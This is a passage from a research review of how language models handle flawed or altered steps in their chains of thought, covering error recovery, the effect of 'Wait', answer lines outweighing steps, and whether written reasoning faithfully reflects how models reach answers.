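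Changed units still lowered GPT-5.2's score by eight points. However, the altered statements are true, and many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the right duration in seconds. The grading may therefore partly explain why unit errors persist in large models. Some failures were real, though. GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 when asked how many minutes it takes to wash some windows.

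Skipping steps tests how models handle incomplete reasoning, and ten of the 13 models lost at most one point. In one problem, Rachel is 4 years older than Leah and their ages add up to 34. The opening subtracted 4 from 34 to get 30, and the model then had to give the answer. Ministral 3B replied 17, which is half of 34, but the correct answer, Rachel's age, is 19. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a similar gap in another problem, worked out the missing steps before answering. Unlike the gaps in the shortened software plans, these gaps are easy to see because the text stops before it reaches a result.

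Redundant steps appear almost harmless, but this test was probably too easy. In one published example, the padded opening already contains the final answer. Ministral 3B also scored 99% with intact openings in this test, compared with 78–86% in the other four tests, so these openings seem to have revealed more of the solution.

False claims sometimes led to wrong answers even when the model didn't copy them. In one problem, a person did 30 squats yesterday and adds 5 each day. The opening correctly gave 45 for the day after tomorrow, but then included a statement that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4, but it treated the daily increase as growing and answered 60.

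### Where the flaw appears

The experiment by von Recum and colleagues gives the best evidence on position. They took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models and interrupted each one 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven alterations:

- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the start of a chain of thought about another topic
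- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- random characters
- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far.

The model that had written the chain then continued it eight times. Von Recum and colleagues mainly measured how often at least five of the eight continuations were right. Most models scored close to 100% on mathematics, science and logic problems with most alterations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least.

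Models recovered less well from early alterations. A likely reason is that a model interrupted 10% of the way through has few correct steps to use, while one interrupted at 90% has most of a correct solution, perhaps including the answer.

The larger models also withstood repeated errors. In a test on logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps and let the model write a paragraph after each. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

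These rates apply only to problems the models can already solve. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model, including the smallest, had solved before, so the larger models may have found most of them easy.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports much worse recovery. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The inserted passages came at the start of the thinking, so the model had no correct reasoning of its own to return to. Some passages solved an unrelated question, some solved a slightly altered version of the question, and others solved the right question incorrectly. Some were also complete solutions, much longer than a single wrong step.

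Larger models tended to recover less well from short irrelevant openings. When the opening was the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest distilled DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, with 70 billion. The researchers found the same tendency in two other model families. Larger models were more likely to continue with the irrelevant topic, even though they were better at recognising it as irrelevant when asked.

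### What "wait" does

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "let me check" right after an alteration. When von Recum and colleagues inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem.

A language model classified the 20 sentences after each alteration. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. But a model can express doubt without having found an error. After a correct step by another model, the same 14-billion-parameter model also wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. The phrase seems to start a check, after which the model may accept or reject the step.

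To test whether doubt causes recovery, the researchers added "Wait" after each alteration in the logic problems. This helped most when an unrelated chain of thought appeared early, raising the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step, it raised the rate by less than one point at any position. Most models already recovered from wrong steps almost every time, so there was little room for improvement.

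A model can also reconsider its reasoning and still miss the main error. In the study that used foreign openings, the 70-billion-parameter model stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30 failures that the researchers read. It questioned details of the irrelevant solution but didn't notice that it was solving the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect solutions and full-length solutions to altered questions, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

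In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the most consistent loss came from paraphrasing correct reasoning. The paraphrases removed most expressions of doubt, cutting their share to 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning became 22–62% shorter. The researchers conclude that the models stopped checking themselves. That is plausible, but some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since a judge found that 7% of the mathematical ones and 8% of the logical ones were not equivalent to the original. The loss could also reflect how much text was replaced, because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning so far, while the other alterations affected only one step.

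Models reason at greater length when they recover, and more so after irrelevant text than after a wrong step. Averaged over the nine models, inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning more than 200% longer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus distorts the averages because its reasoning grew about fivefold even after a correct step. In the other eight models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9–32% longer, while the Wikipedia paragraph made it 53–665% longer.

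### Finding the wrong step

Recovery might depend on whether a model can locate a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues tested this with BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark in which a model reads a chain of thought and identifies the first wrong step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3 30B Instruct | Qwen3 30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
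| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The average across the five tasks rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 84% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, although GPT-4 had the advantage of worked examples in its prompt. The two Qwen models are a closer comparison, because they are the same size and differ mainly in whether they reason at length. Reasoning helped greatly with brackets, deduction and sorting, but hardly at all with arithmetic and tracking.

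A model can recover without being good at locating mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model located only 17.5% of the mistakes in logical deduction, yet it solved 94.2% of logic problems after a wrong step was inserted. The two figures come from different problems, and von Recum and colleagues had chosen ones the model could solve. Still, the model presumably often recovered by working out the answer, without having to pinpoint the mistake. With foreign openings, by contrast, models were very good at recognising an irrelevant passage but poor at abandoning it.

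### Correcting the answer but not the reasoning

To find out when models correct the final answer after a wrong conclusion in their thinking, Phan and colleagues also varied what followed the inserted arithmetic mistake. They either ended the thinking immediately after the mistake or added "Wait". They also hid the question, or made the final answer begin "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often the final answer on GSM8K was right even though the thinking was wrong.

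| Model | Original test | Thinking ends at the mistake | "Wait" added | Question hidden | Answer refers to thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 20.1% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek distill 8B | 55.1% | 67.3% | 21.8% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek distill 14B | 77.4% | 77.6% | 31.5% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek distill 32B | 74.0% | 80.1% | 30.3% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

When the thinking ended at the mistake, all four models usually corrected it in the final answer. Adding "Wait" made these cases less common because the models more often corrected the mistake in their thinking. The three distilled models did about as well or better on newly written problems, so memorised answers can't explain the results.

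The models may recover by redoing the sum, rather than through the internal detection that Phan and colleagues propose. In the example with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6, the final answer gives 3 + 4 = 7 and continues correctly from there. Even with the question hidden, the thinking contained the 3 and the 4, so the model could recalculate the total without noticing that 6 was wrong.

The researchers also looked for an internal signal behind these recoveries. They compared pairs of runs on the same question, both with the right final answer, and calculated

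critique vector = average of (activity after wrong thinking − activity after correct thinking),

where activity means the model's internal activity while it writes the final answer. When they translated this vector into the words it makes more likely, they got "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3 4B, and "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Adding the vector to Qwen3 4B's activity raised its accuracy after an inserted mistake from 77% to almost 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. This is good evidence that the vector influences recovery. On ordinary problems, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Qwen3 4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 71.3% to 70.3%. Adding the vector also sometimes made models report errors in correct solutions.

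It is less certain that the vector represents error detection. Phan and colleagues trained a probe to tell the same two kinds of run apart, then tested it on runs where the model had failed to recover. The probe still classified 64–68% of them as recoveries, so it may respond partly to a mistake in the thinking, whether or not the model corrects it.

### Who appears to have written the step

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters whose mistake it seems to be. The same error appeared either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. Tsui defined

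blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A value of 0 means the model corrects errors in its own reply as well as it corrects errors in a user's message, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. For example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply contained the same statement, it stopped without correcting it.

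Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" after the mistake gave ordinary models much of the same ability. With thinking turned off, Qwen3 14B averaged 11.7% accuracy after an error in its own reply, and 86.8% when "Wait" was added. With its normal thinking, it averaged 84.3%. The model therefore had the knowledge it needed to recover, but didn't use it without "Wait" or thinking.

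The comparison changes position in the conversation as well as the apparent author, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two. A model that receives a user's message has to write a new reply, while one that has just written an answer can stop. "Wait" may work partly because it prevents the model from stopping.

### Training models to correct themselves

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of training replies for ordinary models, the median reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median reply contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 replies from reasoning models reduced its blind spot on altered GSM8K solutions from 97% to 35%.

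In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models that can correct inserted errors may not correct the errors they make naturally. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model saw only correct solutions. The other saw a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training didn't reward the model for producing the mistakes.

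This improved accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

The researchers then gave the error-trained models unfinished solutions that ended in a mistake. Some mistakes were artificial, and others were natural ones made by the version trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the artificial mistakes but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural mistakes but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. When it failed to correct a natural mistake, it repeated the original error a quarter of the time.

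Models recover less often from natural mistakes than from artificial ones, probably because of where the mistakes occur. A model tends to make a natural mistake at a step where it assigns the wrong answer a high probability, so it is likely to write the same thing when it tries again. When the mistake is artificial, the model's own calculation usually gives a different result. The gap isn't explained by artificial mistakes being unrealistic. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial ones for the same step, and at least 95% of the natural errors appeared among them. Difficulty in checking doesn't explain the gap either, because it is easy to see whether a Sudoku move breaks the rules.

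The two fine-tuning results are compatible because Tsui tested the fine-tuned model on mistakes it hadn't made itself, and Wu and colleagues also achieved excellent results on mistakes of that kind. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because the model practises on its own mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning training helps models recover from natural mistakes, but the effect depends on the task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares the two types when a tool returns faulty results. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 percentage points,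 but they noticed the fault less often, by 9.3 points, and were no better at recovering.

### Why misleading instructions do more damage

Reasoning models recovered from most single wrong steps in their own reasoning, but the bad workflows in Box²-Bench more than halved Gemini 3.7 Flash's mathematics score. Tsui's experiment is evidence against deference to the user as the explanation, because ordinary models corrected the user's mistakes more readily than their own. But the users in that experiment only stated a wrong answer, while a workflow contains instructions for the model to follow. None of these experiments tested the difference directly by giving the same model the same flaw once as an instruction and once in its own reasoning.

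Whether a model can solve the problem on its own matters. Jia and Mu found more copying on harder questions, and von Recum and colleagues got their high recovery rates on problems that every model could solve. But ability isn't enough, since wrong equations in Feng and colleagues' experiment misled models on questions they had already solved. Those were older models without reasoning training, so it would be useful to repeat the test on current reasoning models.

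Researchers have only partly tested whether models recover better from more obvious errors. Yee and colleagues found better recovery from larger numerical errors. Box²-Bench doesn't compare its workflows containing well-disguised errors with a set containing obvious ones, so it can't show how much the disguise contributed to its results.

The amount of misleading text also differs. A bad workflow contains several steps that build on its mistake, whereas most experiments with altered reasoning change one step and let the model continue from there. In the experiment with foreign openings, which tested length directly, passages that solved a slightly different question did much more harm at full length than when cut to a tenth of that length.

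Recovery is harder for agents because they may act on a flawed step before they notice it. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents can put things right after an error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases unaided and in 27% with a plan. These rates are low partly because some errors were impossible to undo. But correcting an error often did not lead to a complete recovery. In one test environment, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the errors with a plan but never recovered completely.

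## When the stated answer outweighs the steps

When a model continues partial reasoning, a flawed step affects the answer through what the model writes next. But a finished chain of thought usually ends by stating the answer, so a model that reads it can repeat that answer without using the steps. An altered chain may then change the model's answer only because its last line has changed.

### Reading a chain and continuing one

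*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two routes. The researchers split solutions written by three stronger reasoning models into ten pieces, then gave four weaker models the first piece, the first two, and so on. In one version the weaker model had to answer at once, and in the other it could reason further first.

The researchers measured how much of a correct solution each weaker model needed to see before it first got a problem right. On AIME competition problems, when the model had to answer at once, 94.5% of these first successes came only after the solution had stated the answer. When it could keep reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Models mostly copy the stated answer when they have to respond immediately, but they make use of the unfinished solution when they can continue reasoning.

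When given complete solutions, the weaker models trailed the stronger ones by an average of only 0.17 points on AIME. Yet the weakest, Qwen3 0.6B, solved only 16% of the problems with its own reasoning.

The pattern depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 64.4% of first successes came before the solution stated the answer, even when the models had to answer immediately. The models presumably already knew or guessed some of the answers.

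Jia and Mu argue that another reason to make models continue from an altered step is that a model asked for its answer in a separate turn could solve the problem again from the question. This concern is fair, but it also applies to a model that continues, because the question is still in the context.

### A wrong last line after correct steps

In *The Last Word Often Wins* (May 2026), Garcia gave small open models GSM8K problems with complete, correct solutions that ended with "The answer is X". Garcia then corrupted the beginning, middle or end of each solution, and repeated the test after removing the answer line. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B.

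| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Beginning | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| End | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the end of the solution lowered the score by 76 points when the solution had an answer line and by 4 points when it didn't. The model depended mainly on the sentence that gave the answer. Someone who ran only the test with the answer line would wrongly conclude that the model depends heavily on the last steps of the reasoning.

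A direct conflict between the steps and the last line shows this more clearly. Take 58 + 67 again, with this solution:

> 8 + 7 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1. 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The answer is 115.

If the steps lead to 125 but the last line gives 115, a model that follows the steps should answer 125, and one that repeats the last line should answer 115. If the steps discard the carry but the last line gives 125, the predictions are reversed. Garcia tested all four combinations of right or wrong steps with a right or wrong last line on GSM8K. The table uses the sum to illustrate each combination, and its last two columns give the models' accuracy on GSM8K.

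| Steps | Last line | Answer from steps | Answer from last line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 125 | 125 | 100% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 125 | 115 | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 115 | 125 | 95% | 98.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 115 | 115 | 2% | 4.7% |

Wrong steps did almost no harm when the answer line at the end was right. Garcia concludes that the steps matter far less than the answer line, but this is true only when the answer line is right. When it was wrong, correct steps raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model made some use of them.

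The wrong answer has to come at the end to have much effect. Qwen 2.5 7B followed it in 59% of cases when it was the last step, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a heading before the question. Who wrote the steps seems to matter less. Qwen 2.5 3B followed a wrong line in 69% of cases after its own correct steps and in 63% after steps Garcia supplied.

The same model did need the steps while it was writing them. When Garcia interrupted its solutions and asked for an answer, the model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three, and 56% after the whole solution. It was therefore not making up reasons for an answer it had chosen at the start. When the model reads a finished solution, however, it often accepts the stated result without checking it.

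Instruction tuning doesn't seem to cause this behavior. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the instruction-tuned version.

### The effect of size

Larger models mostly did not follow the wrong line. The table covers problems with correct steps, and its last column shows accuracy when the model was given only the question.

| Model | Right, correct line | Right, wrong line | Followed wrong line | Right, question only |
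|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 28% | 63% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| DeepSeek distill 7B | 99% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85% | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 52% | 48% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 94% | 1% | 30% |

The decline is less steep than the table suggests, because some models were given a more forcefully worded wrong line than others. With the same 100 problems and the milder wording, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The decline with size is still clear, but models of the same size can differ a lot. Three models with 14 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 6%, 30% and 48% of cases.

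The 100% for Qwen 2.5 7B also depends on Garcia's decision to ignore the minus sign that the model often put in front of its answer, such as −260 for 260. With strict scoring, the model followed the wrong line in only 30% of cases. It gave no correct answers under either rule, though, so the wrong line caused the errors.

### Altered totals in reasoning models

A model that reasons at length before answering can check a stated result. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested whether five such models would do so. They took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits of the result wherever it ended a stretch of the reasoning, but left the working alone. They then gave each model the question again, followed by "Below is your previous thought" and the altered text. They counted only problems that the model had solved unaided.

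They call the failure "compromising thought" and score it as

r = D / (2D − C),

where D is the number of altered digits and C is how many of those digits turn up in the model's answer. With one altered digit, r is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if the model keeps the correct digit. An average score of R therefore means that the model gave up the correct result in a share 2R − 1 of cases. The table converts the scores for word problems with one altered digit.

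| Model | Adopted the altered digit | The same, when told the earlier reasoning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | about 67% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Doubao | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1 | about 33% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0% | 50% |

These percentages are very rough because they come from only six word problems. DeepSeek-R1 returned no answer on three of them, so its 100% is based on only the other three. o3-mini's apparent decline after the warning could easily be due to chance.

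The individual responses are more convincing, because some contain correct working but give the wrong total. When multiplying 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the partial products correctly and reached the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the altered total, 159,973,389,714,262. Doubao added two long numbers column by column and correctly got a 9 in the hundred-millions column, but wrote the 7 from the altered text when it put the digits together.

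A random error would rarely produce exactly the altered digit. The models seem to have accepted the supplied total and done just enough work to present it. Their reasoning was also shorter than when they first solved the problems, sometimes by more than 60%. They were more likely to catch the error when the researchers altered more digits.

A stronger intervention worked on the word problems. When Cui and colleagues made the reply begin with a statement that the previous thinking was incorrect, none of the three models they could test this way adopted the altered digit. On the large multiplication, however, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes made new mistakes after the same opening.

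Other evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserting a wrong final value into the thinking did more harm than cutting off the end of the thinking, and that models often copied the value. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers inserted a complete correct solution, including the answer, into unfinished thinking, but the models often failed to accept it and kept reasoning. A stated answer therefore influences a model less when the model can keep reasoning, even when accepting the answer would help.

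### Reasoning with the words shuffled

If models read a finished chain of thought for its answer, the order of the steps shouldn't matter much. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) tested this with recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. One model wrote a chain of thought, the researchers scrambled it, and a model then answered with the scrambled text in its context. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro for one pairing of models.

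| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Intact | 84.2% |

Even when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, they gave the model more than half the benefit of the intact text. Shuffled words also helped on hard mathematics problems, but gave a smaller share of the benefit. Accuracy there was 11.8% with no reasoning, 36.8% with shuffled words and 72.3% with the intact text. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the shuffled words helped because of something more specific than their topic.

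Wang and Wei, unlike Garcia, found that the answer line contributed very little. Deleting every sentence that stated the answer made no detectable difference on two multiple-choice tests and lowered the score by about half a point on a third. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time.

The two results are compatible because an answer line can be unnecessary when it agrees with the steps and still decide the answer when it contradicts them. Deleting a correct answer line leaves the rest of the text supporting the same answer, and Garcia's 3-billion-parameter model also lost only a point when the line was removed. A wrong line conflicts with the rest of the text, so the model's answer can match only one of them.

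The shuffling result also makes the effect of a single wrong step harder to interpret. If a model uses evidence from throughout a finished chain, one bad step may do no harm because dozens of other words still point to the right answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model noticed the mistake.

### Checks for experiments with altered steps

Garcia proposes three checks for any experiment that corrupts a chain of thought:

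- Measure accuracy from the question alone, and confirm that the chain improves it significantly.
- Record where in the chain the answer appears, and flag the problem if it is always in the same place.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

These checks matter most for experiments that alter a finished chain and then ask for the answer. Claims that the last steps are most important are especially doubtful if those steps include the answer. In another of Garcia's tests, the chains had no answer line and began by defining the quantities in the problem. Corrupting the beginning cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the end lowered it only to 70.0%.

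Garcia presents the 3-billion-parameter test as a rerun of the method from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but that study deleted everything after the planted mistake, including any later answer line. With that deletion, a stated answer can outweigh the steps mainly when the altered step itself contains one, as some of Jia and Mu's altered steps did.

The question-only check is relevant to reports of robustness. For example, von Recum and colleagues found high recovery rates on problems every model could already solve, so those rates are weak evidence about whether the models needed the written steps.

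However, the check has to allow as much reasoning as the experiment does. Qwen 2.5 3B got 6% of Garcia's GSM8K problems right from the question alone, but 49% in a related test where it could write its own solution. A model that can reason after reading a corrupted chain can also solve the problem from scratch, so comparing it with a model that must answer immediately would make the supplied chain look more necessary than it was.

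A stated answer is less likely to outweigh the steps in flawed workflows and worked examples. The reviewer for Box²-Bench rejected workflows that revealed the answer, and the answers in worked examples belong to other questions.

### How far the finding extends

Garcia's 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line in only one of 100 problems. It also did so only once among the 70 problems it couldn't answer from the question alone, so its ability to answer without the chain doesn't explain the result. Size can't be the only protection, since DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and adopted altered totals. The difference may be that one wrong digit in a 15-digit product is much harder to spot than a wrong answer to a school problem.

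Most frontier models remain untested. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, point out that the interfaces to these models don't let outsiders write the start of the reasoning. Cui and colleagues got around this by pasting the altered chain into the user's message, but the OpenAI models they tested are now old.

Napa and colleagues tested whether four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could tell that someone had edited their reasoning. The models generally did only modestly better than chance, even when warned that this might have happened. The edits were deletions, paraphrases, irrelevant steps and reasoning borrowed from other models. They did not include deliberately wrong answer lines, so a large model might miss the tampering and still reject a wrong total by redoing the sum.

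## What flawed-step experiments say about trusting written reasoning

When a large model's written reasoning contains a wrong total, the model may redo the sum and answer correctly. The written reasoning then no longer explains the answer. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the reasoning.

### Argument, cause and record

Suppose a model writes "8 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 5 + 6 + 1 = 12" and answers 125. A reader might want the text to be any of these:

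- An argument to check. The steps prove that 58 + 67 = 125, whoever wrote them.
- A cause of the answer. The model answered 125 because it had written these steps.
- A record of the computation. The steps describe what happened inside the model.

Written reasoning can be a good argument for an answer, an accurate record of how the model reached it, or a cause of it, and it can be any one of these without being the others. When Claude explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it gave a good argument for the sum but not an accurate description of how it had computed it. A wrong step that a model copies is a bad argument, but it still causes the answer.

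Altering a step tests only whether the written text affects the answer. Jia and Mu point out that their experiment can't show whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model that doesn't use an altered step may still have written an accurate account of its reasoning.

If the answer changes as the altered step predicts, the text influenced it. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may never have used the step, or it may have relied on the original and rejected the altered version. An accountant who relies on a column of figures would still object if one were changed to an absurd value.

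In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) call reasoning faithful only if the steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and the text discloses everything relevant that influenced the answer. Few texts could meet all three conditions, so it helps to identify which of them a given experiment puts in doubt.

### Frontier models that keep their answer

In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini (2026) altered the reasoning of eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each of 30 problems, Saffarini made four versions of the model's own chain of thought, each with one change (an arithmetic error, a reversed inference, a swapped fact or a deleted step). The model then had to give the answer that followed from the altered reasoning and, separately, an answer worked out from scratch.

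In about a fifth of trials, the model's answer stayed the same after the alteration. Saffarini concludes that the written reasoning did not drive the answer in these cases. The model probably hadn't overlooked the change, since it could repeat the altered reasoning on request. But if a model can work out where the altered steps lead and can also solve the problem, it can reject the alteration, so the result doesn't show that the original steps had no effect on the answer.

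Saffarini also reports a broader faithfulness score, which averaged 56.1% over 1,320 trials. The newest large models scored 67–69%, older ones 50–59% and the smallest 35–42%. In the 2023 experiment with planted mistakes, however, larger models generally relied less on their written reasoning. The two measures differ, and Saffarini's may partly reflect skill at carrying out the altered reasoning on request.

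When Saffarini asked whether an altered chain contained an error, the models identified one in only 1.5% of trials, or 4.1% with a hint. These rates are surprisingly low, given that o3 located most of the mistakes in BIG-Bench Mistake. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the chains followed a template of numbered steps. Saffarini attributes this increase to the template, which let models find the error by matching text. The low rates could also be specific to how the test posed the question.

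### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the influence of written reasoning in a model's internal activity, without changing the text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran each question with and without reasoning. In the run with reasoning, they replaced the activity at the reasoning's words with activity from the other run, one layer at a time. They measured how far this lowered the log-probability of the reference answer, then did the same at random words outside the reasoning as a control. Apart from adjustments for very small values, the score for a layer is

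influence = (D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c),

where D_r is the drop from the replacement in the reasoning and D_c is the drop from the control. Drops of 3 and 1 would give a score of 0.5, and negative scores count as 0.

The average score over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model with reasoning training. It was 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is almost four times as large but lacks that training, and 0 for Qwen3 4B. The researchers call low scores "bypass", but they warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored its reasoning. A model can read the text in an early layer and move the information elsewhere. Replacing the activity at the original words after that point has no effect. Two models also have identical entries in every column of the results, which looks like a copying mistake. The scores are therefore only weak evidence about how much any particular model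 bypasses its reasoning.

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's answer is detectable before the model writes any reasoning. They trained probes on the internal activity of five small models at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Each question had two possible answers, such as plausible and implausible. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the last column, 0.5 means the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the two answers perfectly.

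| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where the model presumably worked out more of the answer in writing. The anachronism result is harder to interpret because the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly, yet accuracy was 12 points higher with reasoning than without. So even when a probe can predict the final answer, the model might have given a different one without reasoning.

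When Cox and colleagues steered the models' activity along the probe's direction, they changed more than half of the answers, many more than with random directions. In some cases the models invented premises that supported the new answer, and in others the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. But the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, so it could have acted on the answer directly at the end. The experiment shows that the signal influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. In a reasoning model, steering had little effect.

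Reasoning models often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's thinking after each sentence, made it answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so a single sentence usually seemed to settle the answer. Depending on the set of questions, the boundary came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's thinking, but only 13–23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's.

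The researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text mattered much less, but heavy damage to it still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison makes damage to the later text look slightly less harmful, because the model could still rely on the intact first part.

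These results are as much evidence for trusting written reasoning as against it. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, and on the remaining problems the steps before the boundary clearly mattered. The later steps may also have had a purpose, because many of them recheck the answer, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

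In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first released in 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found unreliable reasoning without editing any text or planting hints. They asked 15 leading models of the time 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

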